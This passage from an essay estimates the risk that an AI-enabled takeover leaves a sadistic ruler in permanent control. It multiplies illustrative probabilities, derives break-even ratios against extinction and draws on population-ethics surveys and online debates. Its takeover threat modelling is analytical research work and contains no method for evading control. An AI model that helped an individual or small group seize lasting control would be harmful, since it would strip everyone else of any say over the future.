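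Rejali's finding suggests that the taboo on torture is real, since officials who hide torture must expect voters or allies to object. But the taboo restrains them mainly through fear of discovery, and a ruler who controlled every camera and courtroom could ignore it. Many people also don't hold the taboo absolutely. In an Amnesty International survey of 21 countries published in 2014, 36% of respondents thought torture could sometimes be justified to protect the public.

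The same year, Amnesty reported on 142 of the states that had joined the United Nations treaty against torture and found that at least 79 (56%) were still torturing people. States that break the treaty generally deny it. In 2024, more than nine in ten of the released Ukrainian prisoners of war interviewed by UN monitors described torture in Russian captivity. Russia has not admitted that torture is its policy.

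Fear can make a government stop hiding its use of torture. After gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, videos spread that appeared to show Russian officers cutting off part of one suspect's ear and giving another electric shocks. The suspects came to court visibly injured. No officials seemed embarrassed, and some Russian commentators approved.

Public executions are now rare. Amnesty recorded 1,518 executions worldwide in 2024, the most since 2015, and almost all took place out of public view. That count excludes the thousands that Amnesty believes China carries out in secret. Iran still hangs some people in public, and the Taliban have had convicted murderers shot in sports stadiums since returning to power in Afghanistan in 2021. They killed four men this way on one day in April 2025, and officials invited people to watch.

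### What a ban can't reveal about a ruler

Skeptics can fairly conclude that most powerful people will drop a cruel practice once it stops being useful. None of the kings in the table seems to have missed torture or looked for an excuse to bring it back. If many of them had enjoyed inflicting pain, some would presumably have kept torture after their courts stopped needing it, just as kings kept hunting long after they needed the meat.

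It is unclear whether the elites who abolished judicial torture rejected cruelty as such. The bans mostly came when governments lost little by giving torture up, and governments that later felt threatened went back to it. Frederick the Great had absolute power, but he still wanted the admiration of Voltaire and educated Europe. A ruler empowered by AI would have little to fear, and so less reason to use torture, but he would also have little reason to care what others thought of him.

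The bans are weakest as evidence about rare individuals. If one ruler in twenty were a sadist, a random group of eight rulers would still contain no sadists about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The eight in the table would therefore look much the same whether sadists were uncommon or non-existent. They also aren't a random group, because the table only includes rulers who banned torture, and a ruler who loved torture wouldn't have banned it.

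The laws also did not bind the rulers who made them. Frederick ended most judicial torture in Prussia with a single order on his third day in power, and a king who favored torture could have restored it just as quickly.

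## How much weight a small probability deserves

Evidence from history and psychology makes a sadistic world ruler seem unlikely but possible. People who agree on that can still disagree about how much to worry, because they may differ on how bad the outcome would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of something twice as bad as extinction matters far less than the same chance of something a million times as bad.

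### Two versions of the chain

The table shows the probabilities a skeptic and a worried person might assign to the five links between an AI takeover and an s-risk, with the second and third combined. The numbers are illustrative, but the two figures for sadism match guesses from *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (3%) and the discussion of *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* (10%). For simplicity, both columns assume that a sadist stays sadistic however long he reflects, which favours the worried side.

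| Link | Skeptic | Worried | Worried ÷ skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person or a small group gains control | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| The ruler is a sadist and stays one | 3% | 10% | 3.3 |
| He acts on it at scale | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| The result lasts | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| All of these | 0.03% | 0.8% | 27 |

Sadism accounts for more of the gap than any other link, but less than the amount of debate about it suggests. If the skeptic accepted 10% for sadism and changed nothing else, the total would rise only to 0.1%, and the worried person's figure would still be eight times higher. The other three links, which concern AI, politics and how much cruelty a sadist wants, account for the rest of the gap.

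*What is malevolence?* argues that there would be a "nontrivial risk" even if the people who controlled transformative AI were no more malevolent than everyone else. If 1% of the population were sadists, the risk from an average person would be 0.01% using the skeptic's other numbers, and whether that is trivial depends on the stakes.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each probability is estimated on the condition that the earlier links hold. The figure for sadism should therefore be the share of sadists among successful usurpers, who are probably worse than average, as Davidson argues. The later links can also depend on each other. Suppose one takeover in five is violent. Among violent usurpers, 11% are sadists and 60% would act at full scale on any cruel wish they had, compared with 1% and 10% of the others. Averaged over all takeovers, that gives 3% and 20%, the same as the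 skeptic's numbers. But most of the sadists are violent usurpers, so a sadist's chance of acting at full scale is 47%, and the total probability more than doubles to 0.07%.

The dependence between cruelty and control can also lower the risk. A cruel ruler may recklessly start a war and lose it before he controls everything. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* raises the related possibility that sadism goes with traits that make it harder to keep control of the long-term future.

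A skeptic also has to allow for being wrong. Someone who gives the skeptical column a 90% chance of being right and the worried column 10% should put the risk at 0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 0.8% ≈ 0.11%, more than three times the skeptical estimate of 0.03%.

### The break-even point

Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a good ruler's future is worth G, and a sadist's future is worth −B. If a possible ruler has a probability p of being the sadistic kind, and every other ruler would bring the good future, his rule is worth on average:

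(1 − p)·G − p·B

This is below zero, and so worse than extinction, when

B/G > (1 − p)/p

| Chance of a sadistic ruler (p) | The bad outcome dominates if it is more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad as the good one is good |
| 3% | 32 times |
| 10% | 9 times |

But the terrible future also requires that the sadist act at scale and that the regime not collapse soon. If p includes both conditions, the skeptic's p is 3% × 20% × 50% = 0.3%, and the threshold rises to about 330. The worried person's p is 4%, and the threshold is 24.

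The formula overstates the good that the other rulers would do, since many of them might waste most of what they control. If they achieved only a twentieth of the good that G stands for, the threshold at 3% would fall from 32 to 1.6. This correction matters given MacAskill's estimate that the future will achieve 5% to 10% of its potential, though a future far short of the best could still be very good by today's standards.

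The threshold also changes when the alternative is better than extinction. Suppose a country that races to build advanced AI has a 70% chance of a good future and a 30% chance of extinction. If it slows down, it has a 60% chance of a good future, a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance that a rival autocrat takes over. Slowing down is better only if the autocrat's rule is, on average, worth more than a third as much as a good future. If there is a 3% chance that he is a sadist, his rule falls below that value once the bad outcome is about 21 times as bad as the good one is good. So a person could prefer the autocrat to extinction and still favor racing to keep him out of power.

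### Trading suffering against happiness

How large B is compared with G depends partly on ethics. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (Althaus, 2018) distinguishes two ratios. A person's N-ratio (N for normative) is how much more important they think it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. Their E-ratio is how much more good than bad they expect the future to contain. The more their N-ratio exceeds their E-ratio, the more they should favour preventing s-risks over preventing extinction.

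The break-even rule is a special case of this. If a sadist would torture as many people as a non-sadistic ruler would make happy, a 3% chance that the ruler is a sadist gives an E-ratio of 97 to 3, or about 32. Anyone with an N-ratio above that should prefer an empty universe.

A classical utilitarian weighs suffering and happiness equally (an N-ratio of 1), so a 3% chance of sadism is far too small to change the verdict. To change it, the sadist's world would need many more people, or pain much more intense than the other world's happiness. Either might be true. A sadist needs only minds that can suffer, while a good life takes friendship, freedom, knowledge and much else, so he might fit far more victims around each star than a good world could fit happy people. One reply is that simple minds could feel pleasure just as well. But as Althaus notes, many people would see no value in computer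 programs experiencing bliss, and by their standards a good world would take more resources to build than a bad one.

Althaus suggests finding a person's N-ratio by asking how many people would have to live happily in a utopia to make it worth creating if it also contained 100 people in extreme suffering. Someone who answers 10,000 has a ratio of 100 to 1.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) asked questions like this in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, people thought a population needed more happy than unhappy members to be good overall. The researchers' summary, *The psychology of population ethics*, reports that this held even when the happiness was exactly as intense as the suffering, though a substantial share of participants weighed the two equally. A reader of the summary pointed to a pilot study of 172 people, in which the median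 participant wanted 1,000 generally happy people for every 10 who generally suffered. By that 100-to-1 standard, even a ruler with a 1% chance of sadism would narrowly fail, because the odds against sadism would be 99 to 1.

It is hard to know how seriously to take these answers. Participants also thought that adding suffering people to an already miserable world could improve it, as long as the newcomers suffered less than average. They cared more about total welfare when the researchers asked them to reflect. One reviewer doubted that people do this kind of "hedonic arithmetic". Althaus accepts that many people would make up their numbers, but thinks this is often better than making the whole decision arbitrarily.

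Some philosophers reject any trade-off between happiness and suffering. Knutsson holds that positive welfare "can never counterbalance illbeing" and that the best possible population is zero. On this view, a future is worse than an empty universe if it carries any chance of a sadistic ruler, or even of toothache under a kind one. The view therefore gives no reason to single out sadists except that they would cause more suffering.

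Habryka calls it confused to prioritize preventing the eternal torture of thousands of people over an otherwise wonderful future. He asks whether you would want a life that was almost entirely great but included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years, and most people presumably would. The reader he was answering replied that the example assumes that a long torture is just the sum of many short ones, and that good and bad can be added up across different times and people. Their disagreement is mainly about these assumptions. Years of torture can involve despair, which a tenth of a second can't, and the people tortured by a tyrant aren't the ones who enjoy the utopia.

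The symmetric view has its own ugly implication: a world full of very happy people can be worse than one where even more people do nothing but suffer, if the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Their tiny surpluses of happiness add up. Defenders of the view reply that nobody can imagine such numbers, so our horror is a poor guide. Critics answer that evolution biased us the other way, toward judging life worth its pain, because animals that judged otherwise would have left fewer descendants.

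A person torn between these views can't simply average them, because the same beliefs give different answers in different units. Suppose you think there is an even chance that it takes 2,000 happy lives to offset one tortured life and an even chance that it takes only one. The average is about 1,000 happy lives. But if you ask instead how much of a tortured life one happy life offsets, the average of 1/2,000 and 1 is about a half, which makes the ratio only 2. A claim that s-risks are "a thousand times worse in expectation" may therefore depend mostly on the choice of unit.

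### How much cruelty a ruler would want

Even someone with a high N-ratio should care how many victims there would be. Habryka's hater, for instance, wants only particular enemies to suffer. If he tortures a thousand of them forever while a trillion other people live happily, there are a billion happy people for each victim, so only someone with an N-ratio above a billion would prefer that nobody existed. Habryka thinks a hater would need an unusual combination of beliefs about decision theory and other people's values to want trillions of copies of an enemy tortured.

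A simple model shows what could happen if his critics are right that a taste for cruelty can grow like a taste for art. Suppose a ruler has resources R, spends c on cruelty and spends the rest on things most people would call good. Each extra unit of either matters less to him the more of it he already has:

U = w·ln(c) + (1 − w)·ln(R − c)

Here w is the weight he gives to cruelty. He does best by choosing c = w·R. If cruelty makes up 1% of what he cares about, he gives it 1% of his resources, however large they are. With one palace, he might make a few servants miserable, but with millions of galaxies he would cause an s-risk, even though 99% of his desires are decent. Habryka's hater is different because c stops growing once his enemies are suffering, so c's share of R shrinks towards zero as R grows.

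The ruler's other desires matter as much as his cruelty. Suppose one solar system is enough to satisfy his wishes for palaces, admirers and a family, and he has only one wish that can never be fully satisfied. He would then spend all his remaining resources on that wish, even if it is weak. The result could be wonderful if he mildly prefers more happy people to fewer, or the worst thing that ever happened if he mildly enjoys finding new victims.

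The selfish ruler Ruthenis imagined, who hoards nearly everything and keeps only a small population around him, may not want to fill the cosmos with people. If he tormented a tenth of his population, there would be nine other people for each victim, and anyone with an N-ratio of 10 would judge the whole future worse than nothing. Habryka replies that almost everyone wants children and wants their children to have children, which would fill the cosmos in time. That is a reasonable guess about most people, but a ruler who never plans to die or share power might see his descendants as rivals.

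Habryka also thinks a ruler who wanted rivals to humiliate would get artificial ones, designed so narrowly to lose that they would hardly be able to suffer. That might satisfy someone who wanted to feel victorious, but a sadist who wanted to cause real pain would ask for victims who could feel it.

One reader distinguished wishes we would drop if they stopped feeling good, such as the wish to watch films, from wishes we would keep, such as the wish to care for a sick child. The reader guessed that the wish to dominate others is of the first kind, so a ruler might accept the feeling without the victims, but would rather not risk the fate of the world on that guess. Nobody has good evidence about how a taste for cruelty changes when someone can indulge it without limit, so the third row of the table is probably the least reliable.

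### Indifference, conflict and punishment

A likelier cause of suffering could deserve more attention than a sadistic ruler even if it did less damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes trillions of artificial minds doing computational work under terrible conditions, because the most efficient way to do it happens to involve suffering. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) ranks the suffering of AI systems as the most significant of the four main risks it considers, since these systems could vastly outnumber people, who might benefit from using them in painful ways. The paper rates this risk as low if the systems aren't conscious.

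The next table compares such a future with one ruled by a sadist, again with invented numbers. Severity is 1 for a miserable working life and 100 for torture designed to be as bad as possible.

| Cause | Chance | Share of minds affected | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadistic ruler (skeptic) | 0.03% | 10% | 100 | 0.003 |
| Indifferent ruler | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sadistic ruler (worried) | 0.8% | 10% | 100 | 0.08 |

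On these numbers, the skeptic should worry three times as much about indifference as about sadism, while the worried person should worry eight times as much about sadism as about indifference. The severity of deliberate torture can make up for its rarity, but only to a point. The comparison also depends on whether digital minds can suffer. If they can't, the indifferent ruler's digital workers wouldn't suffer, but a sadist would look for victims who could.

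Habryka doubts that an indifferent ruler would create many beings he didn't care about. One reader, whose biggest worry was indifference, not sadism, replied that such a ruler might create them to produce food or intelligence. The reader thought that a single factor slightly favouring the horrible option would be enough, such as efficiency, ignorance, an aesthetic preference or curiosity. If each of those four independently had a 5% chance of favouring it, the chance that at least one did would be about 19%.

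Conflict is another way that great harm could occur without a sadistic ruler. A second reader expected the arrival of advanced AI to involve many systems and factions with different aims. Habryka answered that AI systems would be much better than people at negotiating, and would all prefer to stop fighting. The reader objected that no strategy is best against every opponent, so even very clever agents can fail to cooperate if enough others are spiteful. A belligerent leader could therefore do great harm without ruling the world, by making it harder for everyone else to form a peaceful coalition.

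Belief in punishment may be more common than either side's estimate of sadism, but nobody has measured it well. Readers of the Putin essay argued over a post that classified more than 500 million people as ideological fanatics, including 200 to 250 million Christians. Habryka objected that the post described fanatics as people who would defend their ideology at all costs, but counted people who merely supported ideological violence. A defender agreed that the number was too high for the strict description and guessed that about a quarter of those Christians might fit it. That would be 50 to 60 million people, somewhat under 1% of humanity, which is close to the 1% guess for people with more sadism than empathy. Neither guess is based on measurement, and most fanatics presumably don't want anyone tortured for ever.

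### Survival or protection from the worst

Work on s-risks also competes with work on human survival. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue that our descendants will probably have values we would respect after reflection, and the technology to act on them. If so, a future with our descendants is better than one without them on most views in which welfare matters. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that survivors might reduce suffering that already exists elsewhere, and that if humans died out, somebody worse might settle space instead.

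A later critique of the paper responds that a good future for most people can still contain an enormous number of lives dominated by misery, and that on many suffering-focused views those lives would outweigh the rest. It gives the example of someone in 1921 predicting that moral progress would prevent any great increase in the suffering humans cause, a prediction that factory farming would have proved badly wrong. But the critique firmly opposes trying to make extinction more likely, because doing so would betray people with other values, discredit the effort to reduce suffering, and perhaps cause disasters short of extinction.

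Some people put survival first because it keeps options open. If our descendants survive, they can think further about ethics and correct our mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that futures with s-risks tend to be ones where ordinary human values have already lost control. This is especially clear under a permanent sadistic ruler, because only he would have any options left.

Someone who thinks a particular tyrant would be worse than extinction might reasonably work on extinction first. Suppose a sadistic s-risk is 100 times less likely than extinction, and the same money achieves only a tenth of the proportional reduction in its probability. The sadist's future would then have to be about 1,000 times as bad as extinction for the money to do more good there. This is much higher than the break-even point of 32, which we use to decide which outcome to prefer, not where effort does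 the most good.

### When tiny chances take over

Some skeptics distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by enormous stakes. Always following such arguments leads to a problem philosophers call fanaticism. A stranger could take our money by threatening to torture a trillion people with magic, and if we doubted him, he could raise the number until paying him had the higher expected value.

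The objection is weaker here than it looks, because 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300, isn't a tiny probability. Few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The difference one project can make is much smaller. A project that removed a thousandth of the risk would lower the probability of disaster by 3 in 10 million, so a person who ignored everything below one in a million would turn it down. That person would also turn down a thousand such projects, one by one, even though together they could remove the whole risk. The same rule would rule out a good deal of work on extinction too.

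A better reason for caution is that the estimates are so uncertain. If each of the four estimates in the chain could be three times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, in either direction. Such an uncertain figure can justify giving the risk some thought, but not gambling with everyone's lives.

It is also unclear which actions would help. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* raises the concern that research on sadism, and efforts to reduce it, could draw attention to cruel ideas and spread them. Reducing sadism might even increase suffering overall if it left more powerful agents in the world to fight one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk responds to this kind of uncertainty by looking for states that would be very hard to leave, such as permanent rule by one person, and steering away from them. We would then need to predict only how the world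 might enter such a state, not everything that would happen over the following million years.

### Precautions for both sides

One-person control is the first step in the chain, which is partly why preventing it appeals to both sides. Halving its probability would halve the total risk in both columns, to 0.015% and 0.4%. It would also reduce the danger from callous and fanatical rulers, which a perfect test for sadism would not. Habryka thinks Putin's reflected values are probably pretty good, but he still wants many people's values to shape the future. He also opposes giving control of the future to whoever races fastest, since that would reward people for endangering everyone else.

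The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends other measures that would be useful even if no sadist ever came close to power. These include better security at AI laboratories, more coordination between them, AI designs less prone to destructive conflict, political institutions that make compromise easier, and a norm against taking risks of large-scale suffering.

Sharing power is safer only if the rules for sharing it are good. One proposal for combining the values everyone would hold after reflection was to have a representative for each person bargain in a kind of parliament. Everyone else would concede a great deal to stop people who want to hurt others, so the proposal gave those people extra influence, and for years nobody noticed.
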